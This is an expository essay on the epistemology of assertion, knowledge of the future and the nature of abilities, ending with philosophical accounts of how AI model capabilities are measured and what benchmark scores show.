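Step 4 is the weak point, because other rules also forbid the assertion. If Smith is right that odds alone don't justify the belief, then the assertion also breaks a rule that people should assert only what they justifiably believe, so the lottery gives no reason to prefer the knowledge norm. Matthew Weiner proposed that an assertion only has to be true. On his view, the speaker misleads the owner by seeming to have inside information.

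Examples support both rivals. Stella, the creationist teacher, seems to do nothing wrong when she tells her class about evolution, although she doesn't know that it happened. Lackey concludes that a speaker needs only good enough grounds for believing the claim. In Weiner's example, a naval captain draws on long experience to tell his crew that the French will wait until nightfall to attack. His statement sounds proper even to people who doubt that he knows it. A fallibilist who accepts the knowledge norm can answer that the captain does know, if he is right and his experience is good enough.

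Turri also asked whether Janice should say her ticket was a loser. Average agreement rose from 3.84 to 5.06 when the evidence concerned her own numbers, and people who thought she should say it tended to think she knew it. This fits the knowledge norm, but it doesn't show which judgment comes first.

### When more depends on being right

A similar argument links knowledge to action. Suppose the ticket's prize is $50 million, so that before the result comes out the ticket is worth $5 on average. Someone offers the owner a penny for it. The owner reasons that the ticket lost and is therefore worthless, so a penny is better than nothing. This is terrible reasoning, but if people may rely on whatever they know, an owner who knew that the ticket lost should take the penny. Hawthorne took such cases to show that the owner doesn't know that it lost.

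The same principle is behind Jason Stanley's conclusion about Hannah and the bank. Once an urgent bill depends on her deposit, she should check whether the bank will be open on Saturday instead of assuming it will. If knowing something always entitles a person to rely on it, she no longer knows that the bank will be open.

Critics can reject the principle instead. Whether or not Hannah knows the bank will be open, she has a reason to check, because even a small chance that it will be shut matters when a mistake would be expensive. This account seems simpler because it explains what she should do without making her knowledge depend on her bills. Moss thinks that probabilistic knowledge can preserve a link between knowledge and action without making knowledge depend on a person's interests. For example, Hannah could act on her knowledge that the bank might be shut.

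People do treat knowledge as a licence to act. In *Knowledge Central*, Turri, Friedman and Keefner told 302 people about decisions that rested on statistics. In one story, a taxi destroys Gary's rose garden, and jurors learn either that 80 percent of the cabs on the road were blue or that this cab was 80 percent likely to be blue. Participants rated the probability about the same in both versions, but in the second they were more willing to say that the jurors knew a blue cab did it, and that the jurors should make the Blue Cab Company pay. Ratings of knowledge statistically accounted for the difference in what participants said the jurors should do. In a further experiment with 304 people, ratings of certainty did not. But the data fit the reverse order almost as well, so people may first decide who should pay and then adjust what they say the jurors know.

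Accuracy can't justify treating the two kinds of evidence differently, since a court that relied on either would be wrong in about a fifth of such cases, but the effect on people's incentives might. Suppose 95 percent of the people at a rodeo sneaked in, and the organisers can sue anyone there on that basis. A visitor who expects to be sued whether or not they pay has less reason to pay. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher have defended the courts' caution along these lines.

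Deciding whether to test the robot in the box doesn't involve accusing anyone, so its buyer can weigh the costs. Suppose the robot has a 1 percent chance of being unable to climb stairs, and a test costs $20. If a failure would mean a $500 delay, the expected loss is $5, and the buyer can reasonably skip the test. If the robot might fall on someone and cause $100,000 of harm, the expected loss is $1,000, and the buyer should test it first. Until someone tests it, the buyer can tell the staff that the robot can almost certainly climb stairs, but should add that nobody has tried it.

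## Can anyone know what has not happened yet?

Suppose the buyer also tells the staff that the robot will climb the stairs tomorrow. Nobody could have observed that climb, because it hasn't happened. Yet people make confident claims about the future every day, and many of them look like knowledge. Cariani's *Human Foreknowledge* gives examples such as that a crystal glass dropped from the tenth floor will shatter, that it will snow in Chicago next winter, and that Paris will be in France a year from now.

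*Knowledge of future contingents* (Iacona, 2021) adds some everyday cases. Someone who has set an alarm for 6 a.m. to catch a train seems to know that they will wake up early. Mrs Green has often seen her methodical neighbour, Mr Brown, leave for his walk at 10 a.m., so at 9:50 she seems to know that he will go out in about ten minutes. But nobody seems to know that a fair coin will land heads, or that it won't rain in Britain a week from now.

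All these claims are future contingents, meaning that present facts don't settle whether they are true. A tsetse fly bite could keep the sleeper asleep until noon, and an unexpected visitor could stop Mr Brown from leaving home. But people can also be wrong about parked cars and yesterday's scores. Course notes from Simon Fraser University point out that the evidence for tomorrow's high tide at Spanish Banks beach is better than the evidence for many past events that people are sure they know about. The main arguments against knowledge of the future therefore appeal to causation, the openness of the future, and chance.

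### Causes run only forwards

A glass on a table helps cause a person's belief that it is there by reflecting light into their eyes. If the glass breaks tomorrow, the break can't cause any belief today. McGinn concludes in *Knowledge and Time* that people can't know anything about the future, and that even a justified true belief about it would not be knowledge. On his view, someone who believes on good grounds that war will break out tomorrow doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

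The argument works only if knowing a fact requires the fact to cause the belief. Alvin Goldman, who once defended a causal theory of knowledge, did not require this. According to Cariani, Goldman amended the theory to allow knowledge of the future. Cariani illustrates the amended theory with Anna, who believes that some ice cream will melt. Suppose it is lying on a hot pavement. The heat will melt the ice cream and also leads Anna to expect it to melt, so the melting and her belief have a common cause, though the melting doesn't cause her belief. Under this theory, Anna can know that the ice cream will melt if a common cause of the right kind produces both her belief and the melting.

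The words "of the right kind" are needed. If the heat gave a man a fever, and in his delirium he became convinced that the ice cream would melt, his belief and the melting would have a common cause too, but he wouldn't know that it would melt. Goldman's condition shows how a belief can be suitably connected to the future, but it doesn't specify which connections are good enough.

Causation does affect what kind of evidence people can have. Evidence about a past event can come from its causes or its effects, while evidence about a future event can come only from its causes. Cariani, in *The Modal Future*, compares two coins. Shiny is about to be flipped. President Kennedy flipped the other, Bright, in the Oval Office in 1961, but nobody else saw the toss and he didn't write down the result. The sensible credence in heads is about 50 percent for both. But someone investigating Bright would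 look for traces of its toss, while someone investigating Shiny would look at whatever might affect its toss.

That is a limitation, especially when nobody understands the causes yet. But sometimes we can know even about the past from evidence of causes alone, as when someone indoors knows that the ice in a glass of lemonade left out in the heat has melted.

### The sea battle

A second argument is about truth. If knowledge is factive and claims about the future aren't true yet, nobody can know them. The classic source is chapter 9 of Aristotle's *De Interpretatione*. Suppose someone says today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

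1. The claim is either true or false today.
2. If it is true today, the battle is already settled, so it is necessary.
3. If it is false today, the absence of a battle is already settled, so a battle is impossible.
4. So the battle is either necessary or impossible.

If this is right, nothing the admirals do tonight can make any difference. Aristotle thought the battle was neither necessary nor impossible. He accepted steps 2 and 3, so on the usual reading he rejected step 1. He still held that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one.

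A theory called supervaluationism explains how "A or not A" can be true when neither half is. On this theory, a claim about the future is true if it holds in every course of events that is still possible, and false if it holds in none. "There will be a battle" holds in only some of these, so it is neither true nor false, but "there will or won't be a battle" is true because it holds in all of them. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz instead introduced a third truth value, indeterminate, but in his system even "there will or won't be a battle" is indeterminate, which is hard to believe.

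Both theories imply that if somebody catches the dropped glass in any possible future, it isn't yet true that it will shatter. Besson and Hattiangadi, in *Assertion and the Future*, object that this doesn't fit the way people talk. Nobody finds it improper for a forecaster to announce that it will snow in Stockholm tomorrow. They argue that the best explanation is that some claims about the open future are true, and that people may assert those they know. They admit that evidence from ordinary speech doesn't refute someone who rejects such truths because of a theory in physics or metaphysics. But that person may have to say that much ordinary speech is mistaken.

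Once a battle has taken place, people naturally say that a prediction made the day before was right. They are relying on the principle that if something is true, then it was the case that it would be true, which Todd and Rabern (2019) call retro-closure. Anyone who thinks the prediction wasn't true when it was made has to explain why it seems to have been right. John MacFarlane answers that its truth depends on when someone assesses it. Assessed on the day it is made, the prediction is neither true nor false, but assessed the next day, during the battle, it is true.

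### Whether knowledge can be indeterminate

Cariani asks whether people who believe in an open future have to deny foreknowledge. He starts from a version of Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron's view that the claim that the glass will shatter is definitely either true or false, but nothing yet determines which. Cariani compares this to standing on the border between Washington, DC, and Maryland, where a person is definitely in one or the other, but not definitely in DC and not definitely in Maryland.

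On this view, claims about the future have truth values, so the simplest argument from factivity fails. A sceptic can still say that nobody knows anything indeterminate. Cariani reconstructs three proofs of that conclusion, each adding a different premise to ordinary logic. Here KA means "this person knows that A", DA means "it is determinate that A", and IA means "it is indeterminate whether A", meaning that neither A nor its negation is determinate.

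| Added premise | How the proof goes |
|---|---|
| Nothing true is indeterminate: A → ¬IA | Knowledge is factive, so KA → A. Therefore KA → ¬IA, and if IA, then ¬KA. |
| Knowledge can't rule out what is still open: ¬DA → ¬KA | If IA, then ¬DA. Therefore ¬KA. |
| Knowledge is always determinate: KA → DKA | It is determinate that KA → A, so DKA → DA. Therefore KA → DA, and if IA, then ¬DA and so ¬KA. |

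People who believe the future is open already have a reason to reject the first premise, since a coin can land heads even if it was not determinate beforehand that it would. The second premise nearly assumes the sceptic's conclusion. The third is more tempting, and the logician Nuel Belnap and his colleagues accepted it. Cariani replies that if it is indeterminate whether the glass will shatter, it can also be indeterminate whether a well-placed person knows that it will.

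Imagine someone who sees the glass fall from a balcony and believes that it will shatter. They knew this in the futures where the glass hits the pavement and breaks, but not in those where it lands in a passing laundry cart. As long as nothing determines which future is the actual one, nothing determines whether the person knows. Once the glass breaks, it can be settled that they did. Cariani says that believing the future is open doesn't commit anyone to scepticism, but he doesn't say that it is open.

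Iacona thinks that such views don't explain why the person with the alarm clock seems to know what will happen, when the person guessing heads doesn't. If every claim to know a future contingent is false, the two claims are treated alike, and the same is true if every such claim is indeterminate. Cariani has at least part of an answer, since his view applies only to people who are well placed to know. Someone who guesses heads has no good grounds, so they don't know, even in futures where the coin lands heads. But the person with the alarm clock then has only indeterminate knowledge, while most people would simply say that this person knows.

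A sceptic might suggest that this person really knows only that they will *probably* wake up early. Iacona gives three reasons to doubt this:

- People who say they know that they woke up early yesterday don't mean that they probably did, and it is unclear why the future tense should be different.
- If the sleeper says "Tomorrow I'll wake up early" and their partner answers "I hope so", the partner hopes that they will wake up, not that they will probably wake up. The second hope could come true even if the sleeper missed the train.
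- When Mr Brown comes out on time, Mrs Green can say "I knew it!" She can't say this if a visitor keeps him at home, although in both cases she knew at 9:50 that he would probably go out.

These are objections to treating "knows" as short for "knows that it is probable". They don't refute Sarah Moss's view that people can also know probabilities.

Iacona himself takes the simpler view that a contingent claim can be true. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" can be true today because there will be one, even though the admirals could still call it off. He therefore rejects steps 2 and 3 of the sea battle argument, which treat being true as the same as being settled. Philosophers call this position Ockhamism, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. It leaves ordinary logic and speech as they are, but its defenders have to accept that one of the many possible futures is the one that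 will happen, although nothing yet settles which.

If people can know about the future, whether they know something now may depend on what happens later. In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a pyromaniac who is about to strike a dry match of a brand that has always lit. She believes it will light. The friction fails, but a freak burst of radiation lights the match. Her belief is justified but true only by luck, as in Gettier's cases. If friction had lit the match as usual, she would have known it would light.

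The two situations could be exactly alike until she strikes the match. Merricks (1995), in *A Dilemma for any Theory of Knowledge*, uses such cases to argue that either present knowledge depends on future events, or people can know very little about the future. Zhao, in *Safety and Future Dependence*, finds it implausible that knowledge depends on the future. But anyone who thinks predictions can be true now already accepts something similar, because whether a prediction is true depends on what happens later. Two forecasters with equally good evidence may therefore differ in what they know.

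### A thousand safe predictions

The third argument is based on chance. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped marble has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio accept that almost every prediction has some chance of failing, and ask whether a belief can be safe if it has some chance of being false. A belief is safe only if it isn't false in any nearby possibility. If everything with any chance of happening counted as nearby, hardly any belief about the future would be safe.

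Defenders of safety can deny that very unlikely events are nearby possibilities, but it is harder to deny that very *likely* events are. If a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, it could easily break down. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that even this weaker principle causes trouble for safety, because many small chances of failure can add up to a large one.

Suppose that 1,000 people each own a delivery robot, and that each robot has a 99.9 percent chance of climbing its owner's stairs tomorrow. If the climbs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. With 5,000 robots it is less than 1 percent. Suppose that all 5,000 nevertheless succeed, and that each owner correctly believed beforehand that their own robot would. The argument then goes as follows:

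1. Suppose each owner knew that their own robot would succeed.
2. Then no owner's belief was false in any nearby possibility.
3. So all 5,000 robots succeeded in every nearby possibility.
4. But there was a chance of more than 99 percent that at least one would fail, and anything that likely happens in some nearby possibility.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so not every owner knew.

The owners all had equally good evidence, so it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them knew. If none did, then either a sole owner would have known but the existence of thousands of others prevented the owners from knowing, which is absurd, or nobody can know such things, which is scepticism.

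Unlike this argument, a related one requires someone to combine the predictions. If one person knew each of the 1,000 predictions and deduced that all of them were true, closure for several premises would imply that this person knew something with only a 37 percent chance of being true.

Neither argument gives a reason to doubt knowledge of the future in particular. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine that many marbles fall at noon where nobody can see them, and that at 12:01 many people each believe their own marble is on the floor. If the chances at noon determine which possibilities count as nearby at 12:01, the same problem arises for these beliefs about the present.

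They consider three ways to avoid scepticism. The first is to let a person know something even if the belief is false in a few nearby possibilities. But the pyromaniac would then meet the condition, because friction lights her match in most nearby possibilities. The second is to judge each belief by its own set of nearby possibilities, so that the failure of a stranger's robot doesn't count against an owner's belief. This seems sensible, but someone could then know each of the 1,000 predictions, deduce that they were all true, and still not know that conclusion. The third is to deny that likely events are always nearby. That weakens the connection between knowledge and danger, which was much of the reason for requiring safety.

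Timothy Williamson accepts the third option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* reports his argument that even in ordinary speech "safe" doesn't mean "at low risk". If someone was shot, they were not safe from being shot, however low the risk had been. And if someone was safe from being shot by each person individually, they were safe from being shot. This second inference holds if "safe" means that there is no nearby possibility in which the thing happens, but not if it means "at low risk", because small risks add up.

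Williamson adds that a possibility may be far from what actually happens because it would break a trend, even one that isn't a strict law. Marbles don't fall through floors, so a possibility in which one does is distant, although its chance isn't zero. On this view, all 5,000 robots may succeed in every nearby possibility, and someone who safely deduces that they will all succeed can know it. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Williamson accepts the consequence that, in extreme cases, people can know objectively improbable things. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he says that some of the central problems they raise affect all but the most extreme theories of knowledge, so giving up safety would not remove them.

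Williamson's reply is more convincing for one robot than for a thousand. Someone who owned all 1,000 would be wise to buy insurance, since there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will fail. But if the owner knows that none will fail, it is hard to see why they should pay for it. The reply also gives little independent guidance about what counts as nearby. Williamson acknowledges that in some cases, people's judgment of what is nearby will depend on whether they already think the person knows.

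Duncan Pritchard measures how distant a possibility is by how much would have to be different for it to happen. He thinks a healthy man can know that he will be living in Wyoming next year, because a fatal heart attack is a distant possibility for him, but a man with very high cholesterol can't know this about himself. But healthy people sometimes die suddenly, and critics doubt that a world in which this happens has to be very different from the actual one.

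### Beth's dinner

Even if people can know about the future, they may need a different kind of evidence to know about the past. In *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future*, Ninan (2022) illustrates this with a story about Andy, Beth's personal chef. One Friday he makes a new dish for her dinner. He knows what she usually likes, so he tells his friend Chris, "Beth will enjoy this when she eats it." He goes home before she gets back from work. Beth eats the dish and enjoys it.

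The next morning, another friend asks Andy whether Beth enjoyed the dish. Andy hasn't heard from her or anyone else. Ninan thinks it would be odd for him to answer, "Yes, she enjoyed it." He should say instead that she probably did, or that she must have. Yet he has the same evidence as on Friday, when he could say without hedging that she would enjoy it.

In Ninan's second example, Ellen is in Chicago on a Friday. She checks the forecast on her phone and tells Frank that it's going to rain tomorrow. On Monday, back in Boston, she has heard nothing more about Chicago's weather. She can tell a colleague that it was supposed to rain there on Saturday, but she can't flatly say that it did. Her original statement wasn't just a guess. Frank could have asked how she knew, and she could have told him about the forecast. The same question would be odd if someone picked up a flat stone at a lake and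 said that it would skip five times.

Ninan compares three explanations of the Beth case:

| Explanation | Did Andy know on Friday? | Does he know on Saturday? | Why he can't say "she enjoyed it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | Yes | Yes | It would suggest that someone had told him |
| Modal | No, only that she would if things went normally | No | The past tense makes a stronger claim than "will" |
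| Epistemic | Yes | No | He has lost the knowledge |

An implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying. One proposal is that people use "must have" when their evidence is indirect, so when Andy leaves it out he suggests that his evidence is direct. Ninan objects that people often leave it out anyway. Someone who hears a lawnmower can say either "Someone's mowing the lawn" or "Someone must be mowing the lawn." Ninan also thinks that if Andy knew on Saturday that Beth had enjoyed the dish, he could use that to plan next week's menu, and it would be inappropriate to ask her. But he shouldn't plan on it yet, and it is reasonable to ask her. A defender could answer that a phone call takes so little effort that it may be worth making even if Andy knows. Critics of Jason Stanley say the same about Hannah checking her bank's opening hours.

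The modal explanation has a more serious problem. Suppose Beth caught a stomach bug on Friday afternoon and hated her dinner. If Andy had said only that she would enjoy it provided things went normally, his statement could still have been true. But he said she would enjoy it, so he was wrong.

Ninan therefore prefers the epistemic explanation, on which Andy stops knowing without forgetting anything or learning anything relevant. Ninan argues that this doesn't depend on better evidence becoming available on Saturday, when Andy could call Beth. In a variant of the story, Beth dies just after enjoying the meal and leaves no trace of having enjoyed it. Andy can't get better evidence, but it still seems wrong for him to say flatly that she enjoyed it. The only relevant difference left is that the dinner was in the future on Friday and is in the past on Saturday. Ninan concludes that people can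 lose knowledge simply because time passes.

He explains how with a theory on which people know something if it is true in every relevant possibility that their evidence doesn't rule out. He adds a rule that, other things being equal, people may ignore any possibility that unfolds less normally than the actual world from the present moment on. Andy's evidence never rules out the possibility that his kitchen unexpectedly heats up at 5 p.m. on Friday and spoils the dish.

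- At 4 p.m. on Friday, the heat is still in the future. It makes that future abnormal, so Andy may ignore it, and he knows that Beth will enjoy the dish.
- At 9 a.m. on Saturday, the heat is in the past. From then on, that possibility can unfold as normally as the actual world. Andy may no longer ignore it, so he doesn't know that Beth enjoyed the dish.

Ninan's theory predicts this loss of knowledge only when someone needed the rule about normal futures in order to know. If nobody was around to move the glass of lemonade into the fridge, that possibility was never relevant, so the person indoors can still know that the ice has melted.

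Torre (2025) offers another, more recent explanation in *Knowledge of the Future and Reliable Belief-Forming Processes*. Torre agrees that people know a good deal about the future, but argues that they typically learn it through fundamentally different processes from those they use to learn about the past. People often presuppose this when they say someone knows something, so whether "she knows" is correct can depend on which processes they have in mind.

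For example, people talking on Friday expect a chef to judge from the recipe and Beth's tastes, so Andy meets their standard for knowing. On Saturday they expect anyone who knows how dinner went to have been there or to have heard about it, and Andy no longer meets the standard. Torre uses this idea to explain Ninan's puzzle, which philosophers call the puzzle of easy foreknowledge, and to explain which assertions about the future are appropriate. An account of this kind can explain the change by a shift in what people presuppose about knowing, without supposing that Andy lost anything as time passed.

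In *On Ninan's Puzzle of Easy Foreknowledge*, Iacona (2026) compares three hypotheses about knowledge and argues that the best explanation doesn't need to treat knowledge of the future as significantly different from knowledge of the past. Ninan's main evidence is how a few sentences sound, which alone may not be enough to decide between these theories.

They disagree about what Andy knows, but much less about when he needs direct evidence. He needs it once the event has begun, and it must come from the event itself. He needn't have watched Beth eat, since hearing from her would be enough. Ninan notes that even at dinner time on Friday, Andy couldn't flatly say that Beth was enjoying her meal.

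The same pattern should apply to a robot's performance. On Monday, an engineer who knows the design and the record of earlier models can say that a new robot will climb the stairs at Tuesday's demonstration. On Wednesday, if she has heard nothing, she should say only that it probably did, or that it must have. Her credence can be 95 percent on both days. But a colleague who asks on Wednesday whether she has heard the result is asking for evidence that she could get with a phone call and that nobody could have had on Monday.

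## What is a capability, and what counts as observing one?

People observe performances and infer capabilities from them. Suppose the colleague makes the phone call and learns that the robot climbed the stairs on Tuesday. The people at the demonstration saw it climb, but they could only infer its ability to climb, which it presumably already had on Monday, when it was standing in a crate. A climb lasts a minute or so, but an ability can last for years without being used.

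That inference can be wrong even when the robot performs perfectly. If an engineer behind a curtain steered the robot by remote control, the audience saw it climb but learned little about what it can do by itself. Watching a climb counts as observing the robot's capability only if that capability produced the climb, and the audience can't see whether it did.

### Succeeding when one tries

Philosophers have mostly studied the abilities of people. Their best-known account, the conditional analysis, goes back to G. E. Moore in 1912. On this account, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This explains how someone asleep in an armchair can have the ability to swim.

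The analysis has counterexamples in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes one from Keith Lehrer, who imagined having a pathological aversion to red candy. He would take a red sugar ball from a bowl if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses the similar case of Betty, who is in a coma. She can't raise her arm, yet she would succeed if she tried, because she could try only if she were awake.

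A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. The golfer tried and failed, so it is false that trying would have led to success, but the golfer can still make putts like that. Someone who can do handstands doesn't lose the ability by falling over on a shaky boat. Philosophers call such an ability masked, a term they took from discussions of properties such as fragility. Packing a crystal glass in styrofoam masks its fragility, because the glass is still fragile but won't break when struck. Conversely, a concrete block wired to a bomb that goes off at the first blow would break if struck, though it isn't fragile.

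A defender of the conditional analysis can distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to do it here and now. Perhaps the golfer lacked only the specific ability to make that putt. Jaster later proposed that people have the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to, so a golfer can miss one putt and still have the ability. Betty's case remains a problem for accounts based on trying. Vetter and Jaster conclude that a glass can be fragile even if nothing can ever strike it, but that having an ability, in at least one important sense, includes being able to start the action.

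### Harding and Sharadin's account

In 2024 the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to AI models. They set three requirements for any account of a model's capabilities and illustrated them with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

One requirement for having a capability is reliability. If Kevin correctly calls a single vase a forgery, he may have guessed. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It has some chance of producing the right answer to any question, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic.

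An account of capability must also separate competence from performance, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did in 1965. A person's competence is in their head, while their performance also depends on conditions such as lighting and distractions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) points out that either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite knowing the answers.

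Researchers can test a language model's grasp of grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by checking which one it gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gives better results. Asking also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly, which isn't part of knowing the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model can't answer in the format a test requires but may still give the correct completion a higher probability.

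The remaining requirement, non-coincidence, excludes success that comes from doing something other than the task. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Or he might be separating battered vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin's definition combines the three requirements:

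A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across instances of the task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

Background conditions are circumstances outside the task, such as the wording of the prompt. The definition need only be met under *some* conditions, so a model can have a capability that it doesn't show under others. The word "reliably" excludes UNIFORM. The clause about explanation excludes coincidences, much as reliabilists consider how a belief was formed as well as whether it is true. Harding and Sharadin call an output of this kind "trying", without assuming that the model has intentions.

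### Two ways to answer 57

Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57, which looks like addition. If the prompt also told the model to output 57 whatever the question was, the answer is still correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

Harding and Sharadin offer a test for telling the cases apart. An output is directed at a task if and only if:

1. It changes when someone makes a relevant change to the input, meaning a change to the problem.
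2. It stays the same when someone makes an irrelevant change, such as rewording the question.

| How the model arrives at 57 | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| It adds | 58 | 57 |
| It obeys an order to say 57 | 57 | 57 |
| It obeys an order to say a random number between 50 and 60 | Any number in that range | Any number in that range |

Only addition passes both parts. The evaluator can also test the rival explanation directly by changing the 57 in the order to another number and seeing whether the answer changes too.

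The first part should be narrowed slightly to cover only changes that alter the correct answer. If the problem were changed to 22 + 35, a perfect adder would still answer 57.

A wrong answer can pass the test. If a model answers 56, then answers 57 when 23 is changed to 24 in the question, and rewording the question doesn't affect its answers, it may be adding badly. Such wrong answers are evidence against its ability to add, whereas an answer given only to follow an instruction isn't evidence either way. Harding and Sharadin recommend that evaluators discard outputs that fail the test and check how often the rest are correct. Evaluators repeat this under several sets of background conditions, and the model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set. If they have to discard nearly all the outputs, the result is weak evidence.

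### Memorised success

Even a long run of correct answers can mislead. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Its answers were therefore poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

Another example is BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed that three crude rules could explain most of its success. One rule was that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote so that these rules would give wrong answers.

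Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, just as more early payouts don't show that Bankman's fund is honest. The evaluator needs questions on which the two explanations predict different answers. Changing 23 to 24 may not be enough, because a model may have memorised 24 + 34 too. There are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, so a table could hold them all.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that looks up memorised sums in a table would not be competent at addition, since it couldn't handle new ones. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised *every* Ming vase, he could fairly be said to be able to detect forgeries. The two views are compatible if we specify which capability we mean. A model with a table of every sum of two two-digit numbers can add any such pair, but it can't add in general. Similarly, Kevin could do useful work for an auctioneer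 who sells only vases that Kevin has already seen.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite mistake of denying that a model is competent because its method differs from a human's. A model that has learned a general method of addition is competent even if no human adds that way.

### Where the system ends

A robot may be able to climb stairs with its climbing gear attached but not without it. Similarly, what a language model can do may depend on the software around it. The model's core is a mathematical function that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce text, the function needs other software to split the input into tokens and choose among the scored ones. Companies often add instructions, filters and tools such as web search.

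Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat the rest as background conditions. They consider this choice largely a convention, and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all their tests can count as part of the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, follow them in separating a system's identity, such as its version and parameters, from the context it operates in, such as its tools, settings and budget.

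Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over how well language models solve letter puzzles. Webb and colleagues found that the models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new puzzles require counting letter positions, which language models do badly unless they have a tool for running code. Someone who asks whether a model can solve the scrambled puzzles therefore has to say whether the tool counts as part of the model.

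If every tool is only a background condition, a model that can press a calculator's keys counts as able to multiply large numbers. Harding and Sharadin partly avoid this by saying that sufficiently complex additions create a new model, but they don't say how complex an addition must be.

Suppose a chatbot has a perfect filter that blocks all hate speech. The chatbot as a whole can't produce any, but the model inside it still can. The filter masks the model's capability, as packing masks the fragility of a glass.

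### Acquiring a capability or revealing one

Further training changes the core function, so Harding and Sharadin count the trained model as a different one. If the trained model does something the original never did, the training may have added a capability, or it may have revealed one that the original already had but nobody had observed.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found strong evidence of the second kind. They studied Olmo-3-7B, a base model, meaning one trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. It answered 42 percent of 500 mathematics problems correctly, and 75 percent after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. When they gave the original model the first two tokens of each answer (a full stop with two line breaks, then the word "Okay") and let it write the rest,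 it got 78 percent right.

Those two tokens contain no mathematics, so the original model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the helpful opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data, in which "Okay" began 83 percent of the machine-written examples of reasoning. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting its answers with "Chicken" gave 37.2 percent accuracy, compared with 2.4 percent without the replacement. They found no opening that worked for another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

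A related method is to let the original model try many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model succeeded on 23.5 percent of single random attempts, but it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) gives a rule for judging whether training has expanded a model's capability. If training improves the model's success on first attempts but not over many attempts, it has mainly made existing solutions more likely. If the model can now solve problems that it previously failed to solve in many attempts, using the same number of attempts, its capability has expanded.

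*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines that boundary by the problems a model would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. But by this definition UNIFORM can do nearly everything. Someone flipping a coin would almost certainly answer any yes-or-no question correctly at least once in 64 attempts. Harding and Sharadin's account requires the evaluator to find conditions in which the model succeeds reliably, so one success in 64 is not enough. Failing 64 times doesn't prove much either, because a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64.

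Zhai and colleagues trained a model to use a search tool and tested it on 100 questions that require two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. The trained model solved five questions that the original model had missed in all 64 attempts, and missed one that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22 percent of the time. Another 100 questions, on which the two searches are independent, bring the totals to ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time. Together, these results are weak evidence that the model acquired a capability.

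*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger change. On one reasoning task, a model's score stayed at about 10 percent under ordinary rewards but rose to over 90 percent when the researchers rewarded each correct step. The model also combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference ones. This looks more like learning something new than finding a better opening word.

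### What a score means

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score never measures a capability directly. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability relies on a theory of what being capable at a task means, usually without saying which theory.

Most AI evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, which treats an observed score as the true score plus random error. If a model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, its estimated capability is 70 percent, and every question counts equally.

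Item response theory takes the difficulty of each question into account. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A model that gets 70 percent right has an ability of about b + 0.85. If all the questions have difficulty 0, its ability is 0.85. If they all have difficulty 2, its ability is 2.85, although its score is the same.

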